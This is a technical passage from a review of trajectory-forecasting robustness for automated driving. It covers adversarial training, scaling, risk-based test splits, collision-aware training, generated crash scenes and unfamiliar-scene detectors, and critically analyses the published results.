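Adversarial training prepares a forecaster for the most harmful small changes to its input. Each training step first searches for the change $\delta$ that increases the error most, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered history:

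$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} e\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner search is the same as in an attack on a trained forecaster. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), such attacks raised the error by more than 150% across three models and three datasets. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) restricted the search to tracks that a model of vehicle motion could produce, and still raised the error by more than 50%. In simulation, its attack also made an automated vehicle leave the road or hit other vehicles.

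Adversarial training usually makes a forecaster somewhat less accurate on ordinary data, because the network has to fit altered histories as well as real ones. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tries to limit this loss by also training on varied but physically possible tracks from a model of vehicle motion. It reports "minimal performance degradation on clean data". In tests with the forecaster connected to a planner, serious accidents under attack fell by 100% compared with a conventionally trained forecaster.

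The attack tests suit the remedy because both involve small changes to the observed tracks. They don't show that the forecaster will predict better on a new road layout or with different driving habits. Real tracking errors also aren't chosen to do the most harm, so a developer who mainly faces sensor noise may do better to train on realistic noise.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also considered smoothing the tracks before forecasting. Smoothing removes jitter, whether it comes from an attacker or a sensor, but it can also hide real changes. With ten readings a second, averaging the latest five positions puts the car where it was 0.2 seconds ago, which is 2 m behind at 10 m/s. If the car has just started to brake, the forecast will reflect that late.

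Simpler augmentations need care when applied to driving data. Rotating a whole scene is harmless because the way people drive doesn't depend on compass direction. Mirroring it turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which could help a forecaster used in both Boston and Singapore but adds misleading examples for one used only in Boston. Reversing time, as Huang and colleagues did for pedestrians, would produce cars that drive backwards through junctions and speed up where they should brake.

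### More data and larger models

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, measured how accuracy improves with scale at Waymo. They trained 84 transformers with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training examples, they model the training objective's value as

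$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

Scaling does not remove $E$, but the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. For a computing budget $C$, the best model size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples as $C^{0.44}$. With ten times as much computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. minADE improved along with the training objective. The curves flatten towards the largest budgets, and Baniodeh and colleagues leave open whether the cause is inherent uncertainty about the future, limited data or information missing from the inputs.

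These are averages over validation data, not errors in a withheld city or on a withheld kind of scene, so the study doesn't show whether scale narrows the generalisation gap. Suppose a forecaster's error is 1.0 m in familiar scenes and 1.5 m in unfamiliar ones. If scaling cuts both by 20%, to 0.8 and 1.2 m, the error in unfamiliar scenes is still 50% higher. If only the familiar scenes improve, the average falls while the gap grows. Telling these cases apart requires a second scaling curve for unfamiliar scenes.

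More data can make some scenes less unfamiliar. A type of scene that occurs once in 1,000 hours will probably be missing from the 574 hours of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, but would appear about 450 times in 447,000 hours. Baniodeh and colleagues find that the best forecaster for a given amount of training compute is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and suggest that driving models need more data to learn less common behaviour. However, more hours of driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, three of the cities in their data, would not show a forecaster how traffic moves where people drive on the left.

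*CaDeT* compares two forecasters trained on half or all of Argoverse 2, with and without an attack. Using all the data reduced Forecast-MAE's ordinary error by 6%, from 0.761 to 0.712 m, and its error under attack by 25%, from 1.177 to 0.879 m, so the gap narrowed. For the CaDeT model, both errors fell by about 8%, so the relative gap stayed the same. Whether more data helps with robustness may therefore depend on the forecaster's design, though this is one type of attack on two models.

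The variety of the training data may matter as well as its size. In *UniTraj*, forecasters trained on Waymo samples generalized better than those trained on the same number of Argoverse 2 samples. However, Yao and colleagues found no such advantage with a version of Waymo that had easier targets.

The evidence that larger models are more stable is weaker. In ControlledShifts, the largest of the four main forecasters, MTR, was the most stable and the smallest, AutoBot, was the least stable, but the two also differ in architecture. A better test would train one architecture at several sizes on the same data, as Baniodeh and colleagues did, and also evaluate each model on a city withheld from training.

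### Testing a remedy on someone else's shift

Most of these remedies worked best on the kind of shift they were designed for. Ye and colleagues tested on road shapes withheld from training, using a method that removes road shape from the input. Huang and colleagues tested a constant-velocity prior on people walking at constant velocity. Such tests are useful for checking that a method works as intended, but they don't show which remedy to choose for a new city, where road shapes, speeds and habits change together.

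Unlike the other remedies, the invariance loss was also tested on changed behaviour, where Liu and colleagues found that it had no effect. The other remedies may well have similar limits. The scores can't be ranked across studies because they come from different datasets, forecasters and error measures, and some studies report error in pixels.

A fair comparison would train one version of a current forecaster, such as QCNet, with each remedy and one with none. It would test every version on the same shifts: withheld road shapes, deleted background traffic, noisier tracks and a new city. Each comparison would also need a local model and several training runs. Combinations of remedies are worth testing too. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding augmentation to the motion prior lowered Social-STGCNN's error by a further 0.09 m, but SGCN's by only 0.01 m.

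## Can a forecaster be made safer in near-collision scenes?

Training can make a forecaster's predicted paths collide with other road users less often, but in the first experiment to test this on withheld dangerous scenes, one of the two forecasters also became much less accurate. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), which reported that experiment, ranked recorded Waymo scenes by risk, trained forecasters on the lower-risk ones and tested them on the rest. ControlledShifts later used the same approach.

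### Finding danger that someone avoided

A recording can look calm because a driver reacted in time. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 30 m from a stationary queue, and the driver brakes at a steady 2 m/s². The car stops 5 m short, and its time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) never falls below about 2.2 seconds. If the driver had not braked, the car would have hit the queue after 3 seconds.

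SafeShift's risk score takes both versions into account. It first computes a score for each road user $i$ from features $v$ of that person's own motion and of each encounter with another road user $j$:

$$\text{score}_i=\mathbf w_{\text{own}}\cdot\max_t \mathbf v^{(i)}_t+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf w_{\text{pair}}\cdot\max_t \mathbf v^{(i,j)}_t .$$

The features include speed, acceleration and required braking, as in the toolkit that Navarro and colleagues later developed. They also include waiting time, how unusual the path is, and the time gap between two road users reaching the point where their paths cross. The score uses the inverse of features where a small value means danger, such as time to collision. The weights $\mathbf w$ come from an earlier analysis of traffic datasets.

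As in the later toolkit, a second score assumes that the road user fails to react and follows the lane at constant speed, while everyone else keeps to their recorded path. Assuming a straight line instead would send every car on a bend into oncoming traffic or off the road. Pedestrians and others without a lane do continue in a straight line. Each road user gets the higher of the two scores. The scene's score combines these, with more weight for road users near those whose paths the forecaster must predict.

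Adding the extrapolation to the score changed which scenes the team withheld. MTR's collision rate on the withheld scenes was 0.088 when the score used only recorded paths, and 0.100 when it also used the extrapolation. MTR's minFDE rose from 1.57 m on familiar scenes to 1.64 m on withheld ones with the recorded-path score, but was 1.59 m on both with the combined score. Adding the extrapolation therefore seems to select scenes where people pass close to each other, even if their motion is no harder to predict.

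### Collisions double while the distance error barely changes

Stoler and colleagues used about 170,000 scenarios and withheld the riskiest 20%. They tested MTR and A-VRNN, a much less accurate recurrent network. Their collision rate is the average number of other road users' recorded paths that a predicted path runs into, so it isn't comparable with the rate in ControlledShifts, which is a share of scenes.

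| | Familiar scenes | Riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, recorded human paths | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Collision rate, MTR | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Collision rate, A-VRNN | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| minADE, MTR | 0.72 m | 0.74 m |
| minADE, A-VRNN | 1.99 m | 2.13 m |

MTR's collision rate more than doubled, but its minADE rose by only 2 cm. This can happen because the same error is more likely to cause a collision where people are close together. A path that is 1 m too far to the left can hit a cyclist 1 m away, but not one 4 m away. In a 2026 retest of a safety split, Navarro and colleagues found a smaller rise in collisions, which the miss rate, another distance-based measure, also failed to reflect.

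The recorded human paths also collide more often in the risky scenes. Hardly any of these collisions can be real, since a dataset of this size should contain almost no crashes. The test probably counts people walking close together, passengers beside parked cars and tracking errors as collisions. A perfect forecaster would reproduce these paths, so it would have a collision rate of 0.017 on the withheld scenes. MTR's excess over the human rate still rose from 0.039 to 0.083.

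A higher collision rate in dangerous scenes doesn't show that the forecaster was unprepared for them. A rough check is possible because the team also trained MTR on a random split of the same collection. That model had a collision rate of about 0.06. For the MTR trained without risky scenes, the average over the collection is

$$0.8\times0.044+0.2\times0.100\approx0.055 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.053 for A-VRNN trained without risky scenes, compared with about 0.057 for the copy trained on randomly chosen scenes. The models trained without risky scenes did slightly better overall, but they should have done worse if missing examples had caused many extra collisions. This suggests that most of the rise in collisions comes from the risky scenes themselves. The calculation is approximate, because the published rates average over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and small differences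 between training runs could affect it.

### Teaching the forecaster to avoid collisions

The remedy in SafeShift has three parts. The first gives risky road users more weight in training. If $\ell_i$ is the ordinary training loss for road user $i$ and $s_i$ the risk score, the new loss over a batch of $N$ road users is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\ell_i .$$

If two road users have scores of 4 and 1, an error for the first counts four times as much as the same error for the second.

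The forecaster also receives a risk score as an input. This version of the score assumes that everyone keeps moving at constant speed, so a vehicle could compute it on the road from the observed history alone, without knowing the future.

The remaining part changes which mode the forecaster learns to consider most likely. Ordinary training raises the probability of $k^*$, the mode closest to the true path. The remedy adds a second target, $k^c$, which is the mode with the fewest collisions with other people's recorded futures. With $\beta$ setting the balance, the loss for the probabilities becomes

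$$\mathcal L_{\text{mode}}=-(1-\beta)\log p_{k^*}-\beta\log p_{k^c}.$$

The two targets can conflict. If mode A ends 1 m from the true endpoint but clips a cyclist, while mode B ends 3 m away and hits no one, A is better on distance and B is better on the collision target. In many scenes, several modes avoid everyone, so the collision target alone isn't enough to predict which of them the driver will choose.

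The table shows MTR's results on the riskiest 20% of scenes. It also includes Frenet coordinates, the lane-based remedy of Ye and colleagues, which the team used alongside the ordinary coordinates.

| Version of MTR | Collision rate | minADE | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.100 | 0.74 m | 0.30 |
| With Frenet coordinates | 0.099 | 0.75 m | 0.30 |
| Risk weights and risk input only | 0.103 | 0.74 m | 0.29 |
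| Collision target only | 0.093 | 0.88 m | 0.23 |
| Complete remedy | 0.086 | 0.89 m | 0.22 |

The complete remedy lowered the collision rate by 14%, but it raised minADE by 20% and reduced mean average precision, which depends on how well the paths are ranked, by 27%. The collision target caused nearly all of the lost accuracy. MTR uses the probabilities to help select its six modes from 64 candidates, so changing the probabilities can worsen even the best path.

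Using the risk score without the collision target raised collisions by 3%, probably because weighting distance errors more heavily in risky scenes doesn't penalise collisions. When the two are combined, the weights focus the collision target on people who are close to others, which could explain why the complete remedy worked better than the separate effects of +3% and −7% would suggest. But the tables give one value per version, with no range over repeated training runs, so the extra benefit may partly be chance.

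Frenet coordinates, which describe position relative to a lane, helped MTR little and raised A-VRNN's collision rate by 4%. They are a poor fit for people who aren't in lanes, and Stoler and colleagues point out that a vehicle can follow its lane perfectly and still hit someone at a junction.

The complete remedy reduced A-VRNN's collision rate from 0.099 to 0.093 and also made it more accurate, lowering its minADE from 2.13 to 1.91 m. Stoler and colleagues attribute MTR's loss of accuracy to a conflict between the collision target and MTR's existing target for the probabilities. A-VRNN also had far more room to improve, and even after the remedy its minADE was more than twice that of the remedied MTR. Reducing collisions therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but no version tested here combines MTR's original accuracy with clearly fewer collisions.

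The remedy also did little to help with unfamiliar danger in particular. It reduced MTR's collision rate in familiar scenes by 16%, from 0.044 to 0.037, but the remedied model's rate still rose by 132% from familiar to risky scenes, slightly more than the original model's 127%. The new training made predicted paths keep clear of other people in both kinds of scene, but it also made them less accurate in both, with minADE in familiar scenes rising from 0.72 to 0.83 m.

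### A low collision rate can hide missed crashes

Predicting a collision is sometimes correct. If a driver is about to pull out in front of the automated vehicle, the planner needs a forecast in which their paths cross. A forecaster trained to prefer collision-free predictions may give that future too little probability. Recorded traffic can't correct this bias, because someone got out of the way in almost every dangerous encounter it contains.

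*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures this problem in models that generate video of what happens next. Annotators who don't know which model made a clip judge whether it shows a collision. For 100 source videos, with $C_i=1$ if the generated continuation of video $i$ contains a collision, the collision recall is

$$\text{recall}=\frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}C_i .$$

When there is no collision, the annotators record how the model avoided it. The other road user may swerve or vanish, the recording vehicle may leave its prescribed path, or the scene may freeze. The same measure would suit trajectory forecasters. Evaluations should report both collision rate and recall, because a forecaster that never predicts a collision would have a perfect collision rate but a recall of zero.

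The penalty that some collision rates put on covering more manoeuvres is visible in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), which counts a "false crash" if any of 20 predicted paths intersects the true path of a surrounding vehicle. No real crash occurred in its test samples. One model, CVAE+T, had a high false crash rate at every forecast length, which the study attributes to its widely dispersed paths. If each path had an independent 1% chance of hitting someone, the chance for at least one of 20 would be

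$$1-0.99^{20}\approx18\% .$$

SafeShift averages over paths, so its collision rate doesn't grow simply because a forecaster outputs more of them. But a forecaster could still lower the rate by leaving out an unlikely turn across someone's path. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) counts only collisions involving the automated vehicle's planned path and uses a distance threshold of 0.6.

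*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) aims to make errors above 1 m less frequent. It states that its results aren't evidence of a lower crash risk, because it didn't test vehicle interventions or collision outcomes.

### New combinations of familiar circumstances

A single risk score combines speed, crowding, sudden braking and other factors, so when a forecaster is less accurate on high-scoring scenes, we can't tell which factors it handles badly. Stoler and colleagues' *LongComp* separates two kinds of context. The vehicle context ("ego" context in the paper) describes the road user whose path is being predicted, including its motion, lane, and distance to stop signs and crossings. The social context describes nearby road users, including their relative positions, closing speeds and possible conflict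 points.

The description of the vehicle context has 346 numbers, and that of the social context has 1,443. A network compresses each description to 16 numbers, and a clustering method then sorts the compressed descriptions into 11 vehicle contexts and 11 social contexts. The team does this separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so each type of road user has 121 possible combinations of vehicle and social context.

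In the closed-world test, both contexts occur in training but never together. The training data might include cars approaching a crossing at speed and cars with someone close behind, but no car in both situations. In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts is entirely new. The team withheld the contexts with the highest average Kalman difficulty from training, then returned half of their combinations for the closed-world test.

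Averaged over minADE, minFDE and Brier-FDE, MTR's loss was 14.7% for new contexts and 5.0% for new combinations. Average difficulty rose by about 20% from the familiar to the withheld cases in both tests, so the larger loss probably comes from the new contexts themselves and not just from harder cases. However, equal averages don't guarantee equally hard cases, and there was no reference model trained on the withheld contexts. The tests also used a version of MTR with only 2.5 million parameters, and a full-sized one might lose less.

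#### Two additions to MTR

Both additions work on the list of numbers that MTR's encoder produces for a road user, before the decoder turns it into paths. One passes the list through three layers of 12 small networks each, called modules. A gating network reads the compressed descriptions of the two contexts and decides how strongly each module contributes. If $a_i$ is the output of module $i$ in one layer and $g_{ij}$ a weight from the gating network, module $j$ in the next layer receives

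$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} g_{ij}\,a_i .$$

The idea is that the model can respond to a new combination of circumstances with a new mixture of modules that have each learned something useful. The compression networks were retrained only on the training contexts, so the gating network received no information about the withheld contexts in advance.

The other addition is a difficulty-prediction head, a single layer that estimates how far a Kalman filter's forecast will be off after 2, 4 and 6 seconds. To make this estimate, the network has to detect signs that a road user is about to turn, brake or otherwise depart from simple motion. The decoder can use the same information, although the estimate itself doesn't go directly into the network's forecast. Together, the two additions have fewer than 100,000 parameters.

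#### Whose familiar score counts as the starting point

The paper reports that the additions reduce the average gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%. Both figures compare the improved model's error in unfamiliar cases with the original model's error in familiar ones. But the additions also made MTR better in familiar cases. For new combinations, the improved model's minFDE is 4.41 m in familiar cases and 4.84 m in unfamiliar ones, while the original had 4.63 m in familiar cases. The two ways of measuring the gap are

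$$\frac{4.84-4.63}{4.63}=4.5\%,\qquad \frac{4.84-4.41}{4.41}=9.8\% .$$

The table applies both to all the minFDE results.

| Test and model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap from original's familiar error | Gap from own familiar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations, MTR | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| New combinations, improved | 4.41 m | 4.84 m | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| New contexts, MTR | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | 19.0% | 19.0% |
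| New contexts, improved | 4.28 m | 5.01 m | 15.6% | 17.1% |

Relative to each model's own score on familiar scenes, the improved model has a larger gap than the original for new combinations (about 7.2% versus 5.0%, averaged over all three error measures) but a smaller one for new contexts (about 12.8% versus 14.7%). The claim that the additions remove nearly half of the closed-world gap therefore depends on which model's familiar score is used as the baseline.

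The improved model is still the better choice. Its minFDE in unfamiliar cases is about 3% lower in both tests, and a planner benefits from a smaller error even if the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases doesn't shrink. For new combinations, however, the additions reduced error more in familiar cases (by 5%) than in unfamiliar ones, so they look more like a general improvement than a specific fix for unfamiliar situations.

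The results for each addition alone also leave the mechanism uncertain. For new combinations, the difficulty head achieved almost the whole gain without the gating modules, with a minFDE of 4.85 m in unfamiliar scenes. For new contexts, the difficulty head alone made MTR slightly worse, at 5.17 m, and only both additions together gave a clear improvement. Differences of 1 to 3% need to be confirmed with repeated training runs. The study doesn't measure collisions, so it can't show whether the improved forecasts are safer.

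### Generating the dangerous scenes

Recordings mostly contain danger that someone avoided. To include collisions, researchers can alter recorded traffic in a simulator. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *CaDRE*, change the acceleration and steering of one vehicle near the automated one, then recompute its path with a simple model of vehicle motion. The search gives a scene the full score of 1 if that vehicle hits the automated one, 0 if it hits another vehicle instead, and otherwise

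$$f=e^{-d_{\min}},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the two vehicles.

A search for the highest score alone would tend to find the same crash repeatedly. To avoid this, CaDRE keeps an archive of 4,000 cells, sorted by how much the steering changed, when the impact occurred and from which direction. Each cell holds the most dangerous scene found so far with that combination of properties. In three recorded situations (a turn across traffic, a fast lane change and a U-turn), CaDRE filled 54 to 57% of the cells, while none of the five other methods filled more than 29%, which is good evidence that its scenes are varied. Huang and colleagues didn't train a forecaster or a driving system on these scenes, so their usefulness for training is untested.

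*CrashAgent* (2025) turns written crash reports into road layouts and scripts for a simulator, using language models that can also read images.

#### A direct test on forecasters

*AccidentSim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from crash reports and adds generated crash trajectories to a forecaster's training data. A language model extracts details such as speeds and impact angles from American accident reports, and a simulator computes how the vehicles move after the impact. A second language model learns from these simulations to produce new crash trajectories. The table shows minADE for two forecasters, MTR and HDGT, with each kind of training data.

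| Training data | MTR on Waymo | MTR on generated crashes | HDGT on Waymo | HDGT on generated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.728 | 0.872 | 0.572 | 1.321 |
| Generated crashes | 1.921 | 0.734 | 2.329 | 0.724 |
| Both | 0.692 | 0.703 | 0.546 | 0.684 |

Adding the generated crashes to the training data reduced MTR's error by 19% on other generated crashes and by 5% on Waymo, so this kind of training needn't harm accuracy in ordinary traffic. But the dangerous test scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes, so the forecaster may have learned only how that generator moves cars. The experiment also lacks a version trained on the same amount of additional ordinary traffic, which might have produced the same gain on Waymo. The paper reports no collision rates and doesn't test the forecasters separately on real near-collisions.

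### Do unrealistic dangers teach the wrong lesson?

The main objection to generated scenes is that they may contain dangers that don't occur on real roads. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) distinguishes two requirements: people must behave realistically in the moments before each crash, and the whole set of scenes must contain a realistic mix of crash types.

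CaDRE has difficulty with both. It ignores lanes and barriers, and it can change the steering angle by up to 22.5 degrees. For a car with a wheelbase $L$ of 2.8 m travelling at $v=10$ m/s, a steering angle $\delta$ of that size would imply a sideways acceleration of

$$\frac{v^2\tan\delta}{L}\approx15\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

well beyond what ordinary tyres can hold on a dry road. A limit on the size of a change therefore doesn't guarantee that a car could make it. The archive also aims to fill every cell, however rarely that type of crash happens.

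The evidence on whether realism matters for training comes from driving systems, not forecasters. In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) trained networks to steer and accelerate a simulated car while another vehicle, the adversary, created dangerous situations. They compared three methods of generating the adversary's behaviour. GOOSE learns to bend the adversary's path towards a collision. CAT picks the predicted path most likely to hit the car, based on the car's earlier routes. SEAL also gives higher scores to paths that force the car to brake or swerve, and its adversary reacts during the encounter using manoeuvres learned from simulated traffic.

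The team then tested the trained systems on 100 real scenes with high SafeShift scores and no generated adversary. The realism column shows how far the adversary's turning, acceleration and road departures differ from recorded behaviour, so lower values are better.

| Training | Realism distance | Success | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | – | 28% | 38% |
| GOOSE | 0.401 | 19% | 42% |
| CAT | 0.167 | 24% | 38% |
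| SEAL | 0.108 | 38% | 29% |

Drivers trained against the least realistic adversaries performed worst, even worse than those trained with no adversary. SEAL's more realistic adversaries helped. These results fit the objection, but they also suggest that training on generated dangerous scenes can help if the adversaries behave realistically. The generators differ in other ways, such as whether the adversary reacts, so realism may not be the only reason for SEAL's success.

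A later comparison weakens part of this pattern. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports average success rates on hard recorded scenes of 29.0% without an adversary, 23.0% with GOOSE, 29.5% with CAT and 36.5% with SEAL. CAT no longer lowers the success rate. The standard deviations over four training runs were between 5 and 11 percentage points, so even SEAL's lead is uncertain.

#### Learning from real crashes

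RCG tries to make adversaries more realistic by using videos of real crashes. From about 1,000 surveillance videos, the team selected 144 crash scenes and extracted the paths of 385 road users involved. That isn't enough to train a network from scratch, so it first learns from Waymo traffic which behaviours increase danger. The labels use SafeShift's two risk scores for each road user:

$$d_i=\text{score}_i^{\text{recorded}}-\text{score}_i^{\text{extrapolated}} .$$

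Behaviour counts as safe when $d_i$ is clearly negative, meaning that the person's actions reduced the danger compared with carrying on unchanged, and as unsafe when $d_i$ is clearly positive. The network learns to place behaviours with the same label close together, then refines this arrangement using the real crashes. To create an adversary, the software takes 32 predicted paths, keeps the six that come closest to the car's earlier routes and picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

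Across seven test settings, replacing SEAL's selection rule with this one raised the average success rate from 39.8% to 42.8%, and replacing CAT's raised it from 36.8% to 40.4%. The paper's headline gain of 9.2% is relative, equal to three or four percentage points. Crash rates barely changed, from 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL and from 28.5% to 28.6% with CAT. The gain came from cars leaving the road less often. On the hard recorded scenes, SEAL's success rate stayed at 36.5%. Learning from real crashes seems to have made the driving steadier, but there is little sign that it prevented collisions.

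#### Why forecasters need realistic frequencies

A realistic crash is a valid training example for a forecaster, because a forecaster should predict what the driver who crashed did. A planner that copies that driver, however, learns the wrong behaviour. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025), which trains a planner on generated collisions, identifies over-reliance on imitation as one of the problems to overcome.

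How often the crash occurs matters more for a forecaster, because it also learns probabilities. Suppose a waiting car pulls out dangerously in one of 1,000 real encounters. A developer generates more examples until they make up 10% of the training data, and in half of them the car pulls out. If the forecaster can't distinguish generated scenes from recorded ones, it will learn a probability of

$$0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.5\approx5\% ,$$

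about 50 times too high. The planner may then brake for cars that are going to stay where they are. Giving the generated scenes less weight would correct the probability but also reduce their influence. A developer could instead use them to train the shapes of the paths and learn the probabilities only from recorded traffic.

The crash tracks extracted for RCG could help test such methods on real crashes. One copy of a forecaster would train on Waymo alone, another on Waymo plus generated crashes, and a third on Waymo plus the same amount of additional ordinary traffic. All three would then forecast the near-collisions that SafeShift withheld and the real crashes, using only the part of each crash track before the impact. Collision recall on the crashes would show how often each forecaster predicts a real collision, and Brier-FDE on the near-collisions would help show whether it has started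 to predict crashes that don't happen. Software estimated the crash tracks from video, and they have no reliable maps, so the forecasters would need training without maps and with comparable noise.

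## What can a vehicle do when a scene is unfamiliar?

Even a forecaster trained on generated crashes will encounter scenes that its developers didn't foresee. In those scenes, the vehicle has to detect that its forecasts may be unreliable, and either plan more cautiously or switch to a simpler forecaster. If it stays in the new surroundings for a while, it can also use the data it collects there to improve the forecaster.

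### An alarm based on the observed past

A vehicle can't compute the error of a forecast until the road user has moved. *Forecasting the Past* avoids this wait by having the network predict movement that has already been recorded. It splits the observed track in half and trains an extra decoder to predict the second half from the first. The forecaster's encoder stays frozen, so the normal forecasts don't change.

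The loss $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$ is high if the extra decoder gave the real second half a low probability. The alarm score is the size of this loss's gradient with respect to $h$, the values that enter the decoder's last layer:

$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h}\,\mathcal L_{\text{past}}\rVert_2 .$$

A simplified case shows how the gradient differs from the loss. Suppose the decoder predicts one position with a bell-shaped uncertainty of width $\sigma$, and the true position is a distance $e$ away. Up to a constant, the loss is $e^2/2\sigma^2+\ln\sigma$, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $e/\sigma^2$. An error of 1.74 m with $\sigma=1$ m gives about the same loss, 1.5, as an error of 0.5 m with $\sigma=0.2$ m. But the gradients are 1.7 and 12.5, so the score is much higher when the network is confident and wrong.

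On the *Shifts* dataset, the gradient score separated unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones with an AUC of 71%, where random guessing gives 50%. The loss itself reached only 51%, and the best earlier method reached 57%.

An AUC of 71% is still weak for an alarm. If the scores in both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, a threshold that causes false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes will catch only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. If one scene in 100 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 26 will come from an unfamiliar scene.

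The score did better in a driving simulator, where it was used to monitor a trained driving policy one second before collisions. Its AUC was 96% at both intersections and roundabouts, compared with 68% and 91%, respectively, for the best alternative. Computing it took 3 to 4 ms, well within the 100 ms between forecasts at ten per second. But the test contained as many collisions as safe drives, and the monitor was trained on safe drives by the same policy in the same simulator.

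A more serious problem is that, on Argoverse 1, unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than familiar ones after the team removed turns or fast journeys from training. Achieving the published AUCs of 70 to 79% would then require treating a low score as the warning sign, but a vehicle on the road cannot determine whether to use high or low scores. The team suspects that training on such a reduced dataset hadn't converged properly.

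An alarm that uses only the observed past can also miss a behaviour shift. If drivers in a new town pull out into smaller gaps in traffic, a waiting car's history looks the same as in the old town until the car moves.

### Adding up evidence of rising error

Guo and Su (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, use the forecaster's actual errors and look for a lasting rise. They build on CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a standard test for changes in a stream of measurements. Let $f$ be the distribution of errors in familiar traffic and $g$ the distribution in unfamiliar traffic. Each new error $\epsilon_t$ changes a running total:

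$$S_t=\max\!\Big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\Big),\qquad S_0=0 .$$

The logarithm is positive when the error is more typical of unfamiliar traffic than of familiar traffic. The total $S_t$ can't fall below zero, so an hour of good forecasts doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and average 1 m in familiar traffic and 2 m in unfamiliar traffic. The logarithm then simplifies to $4(\epsilon_t-1.5)$. In the following run, $b$ is 5 and the traffic changes at step 5.

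| Step | Error | Added to the total | Total $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 m | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 m | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 m | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 m | −1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.9 m | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.3 m | +3.2 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 1.7 m | +0.8 | 5.6 (alarm) |

The single large error at step 3 doesn't trigger an alarm, but three in a row do. The delay is three steps, counting step 5. A threshold of 4 would have shortened the delay to two steps, but it would also cause more false alarms.

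Errors also rise and fall in familiar traffic. Guo and Su found that they form a low cluster and a high cluster, which they call error modes (unrelated to the modes a forecaster outputs). The high cluster contained 6% of errors for one forecaster on motorways and 42% for another in a city. Their Mode-Aware CUSUM assigns each new error to the likelier cluster and keeps a separate total and threshold for each. For cluster $m$, the threshold is a smoothed version of

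$$h_m=\frac{2}{(r_m\sigma_m)^2}\,\ln\frac{1-\beta_m}{\alpha_m},$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the latest 50 errors in the cluster, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are the target rates of false alarms and missed changes, and $r_m$ is a tuning factor.

Suppose the vehicle in the example reaches a busy junction where errors of about 2 m are normal. The ordinary test would raise a false alarm. The mode-aware test compares the errors with the high cluster's average of 2 m. If it is set to detect a further rise of 1 m, the amount added to the total for each error becomes $4(\epsilon_t-2.5)$, and the errors of 1.9, 2.3 and 1.7 m leave the total at zero.

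The test can miss an unfamiliar scene because it chooses the cluster using the same error it is checking. If the scene raises the errors on a quiet road from 1 m to 2 m, the test will treat them like those at a busy junction and give no warning.

Guo and Su compared the two versions on 5,000 simulated sequences for each way of switching between clusters. The table gives the times between false alarms, converted from the published logarithms.

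| Switching between clusters | Delay, ordinary CUSUM | Delay, mode-aware | Steps between false alarms, ordinary | Steps between false alarms, mode-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 steps | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the previous step | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Arbitrary | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

Separate thresholds help most in the second and third rows, which Guo and Su consider closest to real driving. At ten error measurements a second, a delay of 11.2 steps is 1.1 seconds, and a false alarm occurs about every four minutes. That rate may be acceptable if the vehicle responds by leaving a slightly larger gap, but not if it stops each time.

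A vehicle won't usually know $g$, the distribution of errors in an unfamiliar scene. When Guo and Su replaced $g$ with the familiar distribution shifted upwards, the detection delay grew from 8.2 to 12.4 steps, with a false alarm rate of about 0.035 in both cases. By the paper's definition, that is about one false alarm every 29 steps. The other test had thousands of steps between false alarms, so the two tests must have used different thresholds or different definitions.

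The reported delays also seem to start when the error becomes available, and the average error of a three-second forecast isn't available until three seconds after the forecast is made. A vehicle could get a faster warning by checking the first half second of each forecast, but errors are small at that point, so a change is harder to see.

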